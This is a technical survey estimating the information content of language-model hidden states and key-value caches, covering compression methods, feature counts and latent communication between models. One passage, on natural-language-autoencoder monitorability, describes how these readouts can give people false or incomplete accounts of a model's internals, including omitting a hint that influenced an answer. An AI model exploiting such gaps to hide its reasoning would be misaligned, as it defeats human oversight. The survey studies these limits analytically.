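The best recent measurements come from *SpecZip* (Kim, Kil and colleagues, 2026), which compresses the hidden states used to train drafters. A drafter is a small model that guesses several tokens ahead from a large model's hidden states, so that the large model can check all the guesses in one pass. Training one can require stored hidden states for over a billion tokens, which take up 34 to 55 terabytes at 16 bits per number. *SpecZip* uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states vary most, then gives each direction between 0 and 8 bits by reverse water-filling. Kim and colleagues measured how many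 guessed tokens the large model accepted per check when the drafter was trained on compressed states, and compared this with a drafter trained on uncompressed states.

For Qwen3-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 numbers each, the results were:

| Compression | Bits per hidden state | Squared error, as a share of squared length | Accepted tokens, compared with no compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 2,560 | 1.8% | 99.65% |
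| 32-fold | 1,280 | 5.5% | 98.50% |
| 64-fold | 640 | 16.7% | 96.45% |

At one bit per number, compressed states performed almost as well as uncompressed ones, including in larger models of up to 122 billion parameters. A Llama-3.1-8B state would take 4,096 bits at that rate. How the bits are distributed matters a lot. Methods that gave every direction the same number of bits kept only 81 to 95% of the accepted tokens at the same 16-fold compression.

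These figures may be too low for other uses. A drafter has to predict only a few tokens, and the large model never continues its own computation from a compressed state. Kim and colleagues also compressed the states of five layers together, so information the layers share doesn't have to be stored five times. A single state compressed alone might need more than one bit per number.

Squared error is an imperfect measure of how useful a compressed state is to a reader. At 32-fold compression, Kim and colleagues spread the same bits over 4,500 directions instead of 3,010. The squared error rose from 5.5% to 9.9%, but the drafter did slightly better, because a drafter learns from compressed states but receives complete ones in use. If a direction had no bits in training, the drafter never learned to use it, and that direction's values act as noise when the drafter receives complete states.

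A few very large coordinates complicate both storage and measurement. Khatri had to exclude Gemma-3-4B in fp16 because some of its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number in that format, and the later layers then produced only invalid values. Large coordinates also cause large errors in rounding schemes with a single step size, such as von Strauss's. If the largest value in a layer is 100 times a typical one, a signed 4-bit scale has steps about 14 times the typical value, so typical values round to zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the few extreme token states exactly. A large coordinate doesn't necessarily carry information, though, since one that equals 10,000 in every text has no variance and takes no bits to describe.

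### How many directions does a hidden state use?

In Kim and colleagues' data, 32% of the directions account for 99% of the variance. Other researchers get much smaller numbers by estimating intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary close to a given state. The two measures can differ widely when the data lie on a curved surface. A coiled wire takes up three dimensions, but an ant on it can only move forward or back, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is one.

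The usual estimators of dimension compare the distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours become more similar as $d$ increases. If these distances are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is $1/d$. When the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the estimate is about 20 dimensions.

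Twenty is close to the estimates in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026). In six models with hidden states of 768 to 2,048 numbers, the estimated dimension was 19 to 22 in the layer where it was highest, or 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the states of all the tokens in each prompt and found that their dimension peaks in the early to middle layers. The dimension was higher for prompts with a higher average surprisal, and shuffling the tokens raised it. The states therefore seem to spread over more dimensions when the text is harder for the model to predict.

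Dimension estimates depend heavily on the sample. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports a lower dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 25 words of each type and 400 occurrences of each word. Nouns had the higher estimate in the initial sample, which contained over 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions.

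The estimated dimension depends on how many neighbours the estimator uses, because states of the same word lie close together. Suppose each word occurs $m$ times and the estimator looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, those neighbours can all be the same word in other contexts, and the estimate measures how one word's state varies with context. If $k$ is much larger, most neighbours are other words, and the estimate measures how words differ from each other. Osman and colleagues predicted that the estimate would start to change at $k = m$, and it did at every scale they tested. They also cite Schulte and Rügamer (2026), who argue that the common estimators don't track the true dimension at all.

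Even if the estimate of 20 dimensions is correct, a receiver would need a map of the curved surface as well as the 20 numbers to reconstruct the vector's thousands of values. The number of dimensions also doesn't determine the number of bits, because stating a position along one direction more precisely takes more bits. At 16 bits each, 20 numbers would take 320 bits, but the geometry doesn't establish that 16 bits is the right precision.

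### Counting the concepts in a state

Another approach describes a hidden state by the concepts, or features, active in it. It relies on the hypothesis that a model represents each feature as a direction in its vector space, and that a state is a weighted sum of these directions. It also relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, which is possible because the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular.

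Superposition can work because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 300 features are active with a strength of 1 each, reading one of them by projecting onto its direction picks up an error of about √299/64, or 0.27, from the others. With 3,000 active features, the error would be 0.86, almost as large as the signal. A model can therefore have a very large number of features, but only if it uses few of them at a time.

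A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to find these features. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. The best-known example is Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

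To name one of 33,554,432 features takes 25 bits, so naming 300 of them one by one takes 7,500. Their order doesn't matter, which saves $\log_2(300!)$, or 2,041 bits:

$$\log_2\binom{33{,}554{,}432}{300} \approx 7{,}500 - 2{,}041 \approx 5{,}460 \text{ bits}$$

The receiver also needs the strength of each feature. At 7 bits each, that adds 2,100 bits, for a total of 7,560. The 5,460 bits used to name the features are somewhat more than necessary, since 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Leaving those out reduces the 5,460 bits to about 5,000, and giving common features shorter names would save more. But up to 35% of the variance is missing, and by the rate-distortion formula the remaining detail can take far more bits than the part already described. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so these figures can't be compared with its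 raw capacity.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, made a similar calculation for GPT-2, whose states have 768 numbers. They used a simpler upper limit of $L_0(B + \log_2 F)$ bits per state, where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits used to store each active feature's strength, and $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. With 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the limit is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for storing all 768 numbers at 7 bits each. The features account for 93% of the variance in the states.

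Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an extreme dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per state, but they multiply the two terms in the brackets, which their formula adds. The correct result is 7 + 1,999, or 2,006 bits. A state in the middle of the text needs even fewer, because it depends on only about 64 tokens, which take 1,000 bits to name. A receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can therefore reconstruct the state exactly from the text, which is a shorter description than the list of features.

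These counts leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) states this convention explicitly, measuring the rate by the number of active features and assuming that both sides already have the autoencoder's weights. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also counts a share of the dictionary's bits and the bits needed to reduce the remaining error to a chosen level. It applies this count to DINOv3, a vision model, so it doesn't give a figure for the hidden states of text.

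Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to measure entropy directly. Their autoencoder turns each state of Llama-3.2-1B into 8,192 bits and is trained to use as few of them as possible and keep them uncorrelated. They then estimate the state's entropy by adding up the entropies of the individual bits. Across 262,144 texts, the estimate rises with the length of the text, then levels off, and is higher in deeper layers. They infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

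The levelling-off might also come from the autoencoder, which has to drop details to keep its code short. Adding up the entropies of single bits also gives an upper limit, because bits that are uncorrelated in pairs can still depend on each other in larger groups. Eighteen bits would be enough to identify which of the 262,144 texts a state came from. One result goes against the idea that more text means more information in the state. Putting more solved examples before a film review lowered the entropy at the point where the model had to name the sentiment, although accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the examples help the model remove details the task doesn't require.

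### Reading a hidden state out

Researchers can also test what can be predicted from a hidden state, rather than count its bits. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well later tokens can be predicted from one hidden state of GPT-J-6B. They copied a state from one text into a run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. When the prompt consisted of ten vectors trained for this purpose, the model predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy. The model also received the next token in this test, so the fair comparison is with a table of which token most often follows each token, which was right 20.1% of the time.

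States from the middle layers worked best. Accuracy was 95% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, and 26% when its confidence was below 30%. All the test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably makes overall accuracy higher than it would be on random text.

A network's training limits what it can recover from a hidden state. Nazir and colleagues' network recovered 24.3% of hidden prompts word for word from the equivalent of one final state when the prompts were similar to those it was trained on. It recovered 3.2% of requests for code from another dataset and 1.5% of prompts from a set of conversations with an assistant. If the injectivity theorem holds, the final state identifies the prompt equally well in all three cases, so the difference comes from the network.

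The most ambitious methods for reading hidden states describe them in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the state from that description. The copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, then trained together with reconstruction accuracy as the reward. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance, up from 30 to 40% after the first stage.

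The descriptions are under 500 tokens long, so at 17 bits per token they can carry at most 8,500 bits. Ordinary English carries only 1 to 4 bits per token, which would give a 500-token description 500 to 2,000 bits. That is a small amount of information from which to reconstruct most of the hidden state's variance, although the copy that rebuilds the state also contributes a great deal of knowledge from its weights.

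A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the description only has to identify the state, which a sentence can do while being wrong about what the state does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a related proof. If one copy consistently swapped the meanings of words and the other swapped them back, every reconstruction would be just as good, but a person would read false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report that the descriptions usually get the theme right but often get details wrong, such as which king of a dynasty a text mentions. Even a false description can narrow down the vector, so this objection doesn't affect the count of bits, only what the description can tell us about their content.

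Denamganaï also tested how much detail the descriptions preserve in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among several versions that each had one or two claims changed. Given the transcript, it closed 92 to 100% of the gap between its score with mismatched evidence and a perfect score. Given only the description of a hidden state, it closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Readers of the Qwen descriptions did much better at telling which conversation a state came from, at 58 to 74%. Another test showed that the descriptions left out usable information. A simple linear probe could tell from the hidden state whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

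Conversely, a description can make information available that the model couldn't get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than when given the text. The text already contained the answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the descriptions increased the usable information for Qwen without adding Shannon information.

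Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction can make a description less useful. After the first 100 rounds of joint training, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They suspect that such facts contribute little to the reconstruction, so other details displace them. Training minimizes squared error, which weights each direction by its variance, whether or not any reader needs it.

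### The estimates in bits

The vectors below differ in width, and the remaining errors are not all measured on the same scale, so the figures show the range of answers rather than a ranking of models.

| What the figure counts | Model (numbers per vector) | Bits per vector | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at 16 bits per number | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | 65,536 | none |
| Values that stay distinguishable when the batch size changes | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | at most 25,700 | 1.3% of the vector's length |
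| An English description of up to 500 tokens, at full token capacity | three Claude models (unpublished) | at most 8,500 | 20–40% of the variance |
| The names of 300 active features, with 7 bits for each strength | Claude 3 Sonnet (unpublished) | 7,560 | up to 35% of the variance |
| The Gaussian example at $D = 0.1$ | none (4,096) | 7,135 | 2.9% of the variance |
| What a drafter needs to keep 99.65% of its accepted tokens | Qwen3-4B (2,560) | 2,560 | 1.8% of the squared length |
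| The names and strengths of 65 active features | GPT-2 (768) | 1,405 | 7% of the variance |
| What a drafter needs to keep 96.45% of its accepted tokens | Qwen3-4B (2,560) | 640 | 16.7% of the squared length |
| The Gaussian example at $D = 1$ | none (4,096) | 332 | 29% of the variance |
| Position along 20 local directions, at 16 bits each | six models (768 to 2,048) | 320 | unknown |

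## How far can a key-value cache be compressed?

Compressing a cache is also a way to measure how much information it holds. If engineers remove bits and the model answers test questions equally well, those bits were redundant for those questions. A Llama-3.1-8B cache entry takes up 1,048,576 bits in the usual 16-bit format. Current methods reduce this almost sixfold with no loss detectable on standard tests, and almost thirteenfold with a moderate loss. The larger reduction leaves about 82,000 bits per entry, nearly 5,000 times the 16.97 bits of a token.

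Engineers can store fewer bits per number, fewer numbers per position, or fewer positions. Many recent methods combine these.

### Fewer bits per number

The simplest approach rounds every number to one of a few levels. With eight levels, each number takes three bits, so an entry takes 65,536 × 3 = 196,608 bits, about 11,600 times as many as a token. As with hidden states, rounding is difficult because some channels (single coordinates of the keys or values, followed across all positions) hold much larger numbers than the rest.

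*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by first multiplying each key or value vector by a random rotation matrix. The rotation preserves lengths and angles but spreads any large coordinate across all the others. Every coordinate then follows nearly the same Gaussian distribution, whatever the original vector was, so one fixed list of levels works for all of them. For 3 bits, *PolyKV* (2026) gives the levels as ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152 standard deviations, so a coordinate of 0.9 rounds to 0.756. The system undoes the rotation when it needs the vector.

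With $b$ bits per number, the expected squared error, as a share of the vector's squared length, satisfies

$$D \le \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}$$

Zandieh and colleagues also prove that no method using $b$ bits per number can guarantee an error below $1/4^b$ for every vector. At 3 bits, TurboQuant's error is about 3% and the lower bound is 1.6%. Guaranteeing an error of 3% takes at least 2.5 bits per number, so a better general-purpose code could save only about half a bit. The bound holds because a vector that points in a random direction has no pattern to exploit, but methods that learn the patterns in real keys and values can do better.

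Rounding also biases attention scores, which are inner products of queries and keys. Each level is the average of the numbers that round to it, so the stored vectors are too short. At 1 bit per number, TurboQuant's error is 36%, and inner products shrink by the same percentage on average. A second version therefore uses one of its $b$ bits per number to encode the remaining error, which makes the inner products correct on average.

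Zandieh and colleagues report that their method, TurboQuant, compresses caches to 3.5 bits per number with no loss of quality and to 2.5 with a marginal loss. Perplexity shows losses at milder compression. In *RATEQUANT*, Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that TurboQuant raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.24 to 10.92 at 3.5 bits and to 13.18 at 2.5 bits, which adds 0.09 and 0.36 bits of surprisal per token. They then moved bits from attention heads whose errors hardly affect the model's predictions to heads whose errors affect them most. With the same total number of bits, this reduced the added surprisal to 0.04 and 0.19 bits.

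Quality drops sharply below 3 bits. In *SPECTRA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran TurboQuant with Llama-3.1-8B on eight tasks from LongBench, a collection of tests with long documents. The average score was 53.2 without compression, 53.1 at 3 bits and 47.1 at 2 bits. Going from 3 bits to 2 roughly quadruples TurboQuant's squared error, from 3% to 12%.

Compressing values can do more harm than compressing keys. Ha, Lee and Jeon (2026), in *KV-COBRA*, split 7 bits between each key number and the value number paired with it. With 3 bits for the key and 4 for the value, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 6.5, compared with 5.7 for the uncompressed cache. With 5 bits for the key and 2 for the value, it was over 500.

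### Fewer numbers per position

A layer's key channels are originally correlated, and none stands out as more important. Zhang, Wu and colleagues rotate the keys of Llama-3.1-8B and other models into their principal directions, computed from sample texts. The new channels are uncorrelated, and a quarter of them hold 96% of the keys' energy (the sum of the squared numbers). Reverse water-filling, the rule used for the compressed drafter states, then decides how many bits each channel gets. The weakest channels get none and are dropped, so the same rule both removes dimensions and reduces precision.

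This allows more compression before quality drops. At 7.7-fold compression, or about 137,000 bits per entry, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.0 on the LongBench tasks, slightly more than with the full cache. It scored 51.9 at 8.8-fold and 48.8 at 11-fold compression. The apparent gain at 7.7-fold comes from a single task, code completion across a repository, where the score rose from 57.1 to 63.4. Without that task, the average is the same as with the full cache.

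Errors in the cache affect the model only through attention's output. An error in a key channel does little harm if the queries barely use that channel, and an error in a value does little harm if its position gets little attention. In *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) prove that for small, independent errors, the expected output error splits into a key part, weighted by how much the queries use each channel, and a value part, weighted by how much attention each position gets. They use the channel weights to allocate bits. At 5.8-fold compression, or about 180,000 bits per entry, Llama-3.1-8B stayed within two standard errors of its uncompressed score on all nine measures of retrieval, mathematics and other tasks.

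### One code for several numbers

A code that rounds numbers one at a time needs at least one bit for each number it keeps. A codebook for groups of numbers can use less than one bit per number, and it can take advantage of dependencies between the numbers in a group. In *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression*, Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) split each key or value into groups of eight numbers and replace each group with the closest of 1,024 stored patterns. The index of a pattern takes 10 bits, or 1.25 bits per number. The keys also need a 16-bit scale per layer, which adds 0.016 bits per key number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the total is 82,432 bits per entry.

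The choice of which eight channels to group mattered most. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 8.5 when correlated channels were grouped, and to 10.2 when neighbouring channels were grouped regardless of correlation. Zuo and colleagues report 10.2 for the same model with no compression, so the set-ups differ, and perplexities are comparable only within one paper. The chat version's average score on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 63.9 to 59.2.

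The model still works when this method stores the values at 1.25 bits per number. The failure that Ha and colleagues saw at 2 bits was therefore due more to a poor encoding than to the amount of information in the values.

The stated rates leave out the latest 64 positions, which Cheong and colleagues keep at full precision in these tests. Including them raises the average from 1.26 to 1.7 bits per number in a text of 2,048 tokens, but makes almost no difference in a text of 64,000 tokens.

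### Fewer positions

Eviction deletes the entries of positions that seem unimportant. If a position has attention weight $a$, deleting it makes the softmax scale the other weights up by $1/(1-a)$, which moves a share $a$ of the attention to them. *RDKV* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sums this share over all queries to decide how many bits each position's values get. Positions with the most attention keep 16 bits per number, others get 8, 4 or 2, and the rest get none, which is eviction.

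Combining eviction with lower precision works better than using either alone. With memory for 512 full-precision positions per layer, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.2 on 16 LongBench tasks using both methods, 47.2 using eviction alone and 40.6 using lower precision alone. With the full cache, it averaged 49.8.

Merging replaces several entries with one. If two positions have identical keys, attention always gives them equal weight, so a single entry with the average of their values, counted twice, produces exactly the same output. The error grows as the keys become less similar.

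Learned compaction replaces many cache entries with a few trained ones. In an extreme case, Tarasov and colleagues trained one vector per layer, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192 tokens from them. The vectors affect later positions only through their keys and values, so the text fitted into the space of one ordinary cache entry, or 128 bits per token. As with other packed vectors, though, each text needs its own search, and a model that can recite the text may still be unable to use it.

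The table gives the average bits per position for Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in its chat version. Only rows that use the same test are comparable. NovaKV is a codebook method that Cheong and colleagues used for comparison.

| Method | Bits per position | Multiple of one token | Test | Score with full cache | Score after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant, 3 bits per number | 196,608 | 11,600 | LongBench, 8 tasks | 53.2 | 53.1 |
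| Laus and colleagues | 180,000 | 10,600 | GSM8K | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| SPECTRA, 7.7-fold | 137,000 | 8,100 | LongBench, 8 tasks | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| TurboQuant, 2 bits per number | 131,072 | 7,700 | LongBench, 8 tasks | 53.2 | 47.1 |
| SPECTRA, 11-fold | 94,300 | 5,600 | LongBench, 8 tasks | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| NovaKV, 1.375 bits for keys and 1.25 for values | 86,016 | 5,100 | finding a fact in 64,000 tokens | 98.2 | 1.8 |
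| Cheong and colleagues | 82,432 | 4,900 | finding a fact in 64,000 tokens | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| RDKV, memory for 256 full positions | 26,000 | 1,500 | LongBench, 16 tasks | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| RDKV, memory for 1,024 full positions | 8,200 | 480 | RULER at 128,000 tokens | 79.9 | 67.0 |

### Losses that average scores hide

NovaKV's score of 1.8 would be hard to guess from its results on short tasks. On the six general tests it averaged 53.3, the same as NSNQuant, another codebook method. When the model had to find a fact in a text of 64,000 tokens, NSNQuant succeeded 82% of the time. NovaKV succeeded 85% of the time at 4,000 tokens, so its failure depends on length. One possible reason is that it fits its codebook to keys that already encode position, using sample texts of only 2,048 tokens. In fairness to NovaKV, Cheong and colleagues chose this setting themselves because its own paper gives none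 for such a low rate.

Long reasoning is another hard test, because the model repeatedly uses its own compressed steps and an early error can affect everything after it. On the general tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 71.0 with NovaKV and 72.5 with Cheong and colleagues' method. On competition mathematics, science and programming, a version of the model trained for long reasoning averaged 12.9 with NovaKV, 60.6 with Cheong and colleagues' method, and 67.2 with the full cache. Compression at such low rates can cause reasoning models to repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

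No single test reveals every weakness of a compression method. Laus and colleagues tested PALU, which in their set-up removes 30% of the dimensions and stores the rest at 4 bits. With it, Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well as with the full cache on LongBench and on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests with artificial long texts, but its GSM8K score dropped from 78.9% to 61.7%. KVQuant, which keeps every dimension, lost only 3.5 points on GSM8K but 14 on RULER at 4,000 tokens.

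Multiple-choice tests are especially insensitive to compression errors. When Ha and colleagues compressed only the keys of Llama-3.1-8B to 1 bit per number, the average score on five such tests fell from 55.4 to 51.6, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.3.

With a fixed memory budget, longer texts must be compressed more. RDKV with memory for 1,024 full positions lost 0.35 points on LongBench, where the texts average about 10,000 tokens. On RULER, it lost nothing at 4,000 tokens, 2 points at 32,000 and 13 points at 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the budget allows an average of 8,192 bits per position, or one bit for every eight cached numbers.

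These tests also tend to put the question in the prompt, so the model has read it before the system decides what to keep. A user who asks something else later may need entries that the system has already deleted. If a text states $n$ unrelated yes-or-no facts and the system knows which one the user will ask about, it needs to keep only one bit. If it doesn't know, and the model must be able to answer any of the questions, the memory needs $n$ bits, because someone could recover every fact by restoring the memory before each question.

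Some eviction methods try to avoid this dependence on the question. One that Ha and colleagues mention, KVzip, scores an entry by how much the model needs it to reconstruct the original text. The results for RDKV don't show how well the model would answer a second, unrelated question, so its rates of 26,000 and 8,200 bits per position may not be enough for one.

### How much must a memory hold to repeat a text?

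Exact copying sets a lower limit for any memory. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider models such as Mamba, which keep a state of fixed size in place of a growing cache. Suppose such a model reads $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ items and then has to repeat them. Everything it writes depends on its state after the last token. If there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states, the model can write at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different texts, and so

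$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

To succeed at least half the time, the state needs at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits. Each bit below that halves the best possible success rate, so a state ten bits too small succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. With Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, each random token needs 16.97 bits, so a text of 128,000 random tokens needs 2.17 million bits. That is about the size of two uncompressed cache entries, while the actual cache has 128,000. Predictable text needs fewer bits, because the memory has to hold only what the model can't predict.

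In practice, models with a fixed state fail well before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. A 300-letter string has only 1,410 bits and would fit in 45 32-bit numbers, yet the transformers needed a hundred times fewer examples to learn the task. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on slightly longer strings, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

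The same difference appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Pythia, a family of transformers, was much better than Mamba at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt, although Mamba had the lower perplexity. Some newer designs, such as Qwen3.6-27B, combine the two approaches.

### Why a compressed cache is still so large

The bound on a new entry's entropy implies that a cache needs about 17 bits per position to identify a random text, and only a few bits per position for text that the model predicts well. The smallest entries that still let Llama-3.1-8B reliably find facts in long texts, without deleting any positions, have 82,432 bits each. Most of the extra bits store results the model has already computed, in a form that attention can read in one step, rather than additional information about the text.

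In Jelassi and colleagues' construction for copying text, a transformer takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds where the same $n$ tokens occur in the original, and writes the token that follows. Each cache entry therefore needs a key that identifies the preceding $n$ tokens and a value that identifies the next one. With $n = 5$, every token in the text contributes to five keys and one value. A plain list of tokens contains the same information without this repetition, but the model would have to search through the list at every step.

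Llama-3.1-8B performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, or about 16 billion. A text of 10,000 tokens fits into 21 kilobytes as token numbers, but rebuilding its keys and values from them takes about 160 trillion operations. A cache saves the model from repeating that work for every token it writes. The model instead reads 1.3 gigabytes of stored keys and values for each new token, or about 100 megabytes if each token's entry is compressed to 82,432 bits.

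The need for quick access also rules out the most efficient codes. *FibQuant* (2026) points out that attention must be able to read any entry directly, so cache codes give every entry the same number of bits and encode it independently of the others. Storing each entry as a correction to a prediction from the previous ones could take far fewer bits, but the system would then have to decode 4,999 entries before it could read the one at position 5,000. Within these restrictions, *FibQuant* reaches 34-fold compression on the small model GPT-2, or about half a bit per number. Attention's output stays close to its original direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, but this doesn't show that the model's answers stay the same.

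All these methods compress the cache of a model that was trained with an uncompressed one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is designed with compression built in, and its cache for the full context takes less than a tenth as many bits per token as Llama-3.1-8B's cache does at 1.26 bits per number.

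## Does a model gain more from another model's vectors than from its text?

Several research groups have passed hidden states or caches, the stored vectors that spare a model from repeating computation, from one model to another in place of text. Receivers usually score higher with these vectors than with text from the same sender, and start answering sooner. But in some of the best-known systems, the receiver does just as well with vectors made for an unrelated question, so its gain can't come from the content of the message. Other systems do convey content, most clearly when the sender has information the receiver lacks. None of these experiments compares text and vectors with the same number of bits transmitted.

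### What a model can send

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey that compares 18 systems, distinguishes between sending embeddings, hidden states and cache entries. The option closest to text is a soft embedding. Instead of drawing one token, the sender averages the embeddings $e(v)$ of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_v p(v)\,e(v)$$

If the sender gives "12" a probability of 90% and "13" a probability of 10%, the weighted average of their embeddings is close to the embedding of "12" but shifted slightly towards "13". A receiver could detect this uncertainty from the average, but not from a sampled "12". When the sender passes hidden states instead, they usually come from the last layer. Cache entries are the largest messages, at 144 KiB, or about 1.2 million bits, per position in Qwen3-8B.

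Copies of one model can read each other's vectors directly, although a copy that also has the sender's text gains no information from them. Different models represent the same text in unrelated coordinates. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) tested pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape. When Qwen3-4B answered from Qwen3-8B's cache instead of its own, accuracy on ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) fell only from 87.0% to 83.5%. When Qwen3-8B answered from Qwen3-4B's cache, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 39.2%, and two smaller models did no better than guessing.

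A translation between two models can be a single matrix $W$. Researchers run both models on the same texts, collect the sender's states in a matrix $X$ and the receiver's in $Y$, and find the $W$ that minimizes

$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression, and the second term keeps the entries of $W$ small. *StateBridge* (2026) also uses orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections and so preserves lengths and angles. Most other systems train a small network for each pair of models.

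### Four systems and their reported gains

Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has both models read the same prompt. A trained network called a fuser combines the two models' cache entries for each token and adds the result to the receiver's cache as a correction. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes the version with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, whose fuser has 478 million parameters, almost as many as either model. On ARC-Challenge, the receiver scored 39.9% alone, 49.5% with a text message from the sender and 54.0% with C2C.

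LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, needs no training because its agents are copies of one model. Each agent reasons in vectors for some steps, then passes its entire cache to the next agent, which places it before its own cache. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that LatentMAS raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 points over text and was about four times as fast.

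*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a method in which one model sends its last-layer hidden states to another. The sender writes a plan for a household task in the simulated environment ALFWorld, and a small trained adapter rescales the hidden state behind each token of the plan before the receiver gets it. With Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, Interlat completed 70.9% of tasks in rooms absent from its training data, compared with 60.8% when the same plan arrived as text and 58.4% with no plan. However, a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on complete text plans completed 70.8%, and one fine-tuned without any plans completed 70.3%. The apparent ten-point advantage over text therefore depends mostly on the choice of baseline.

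To send a full-length message in Interlat, the sender still has to write out its plan, because the hidden states come from generating it. Du and colleagues' reported speed-up of up to 24-fold comes from shortening the message to eight vectors, which cut the time to produce it from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds. With eight vectors from a sender trained to produce short messages, a Qwen2.5-7B receiver completed 66.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, up from 62.1% without a message. In unfamiliar rooms, it completed 60.5%, slightly less than the 62.2% without a message.

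In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate the sender's whole cache, an approach they call dense latent communication. Their method removes position information from the sender's keys and pairs each receiver layer with a sender layer at a similar relative depth. It then translates each group of keys and values with separate small networks and adds position information in the receiver's format. The networks first learn to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to produce caches that lead to correct answers.

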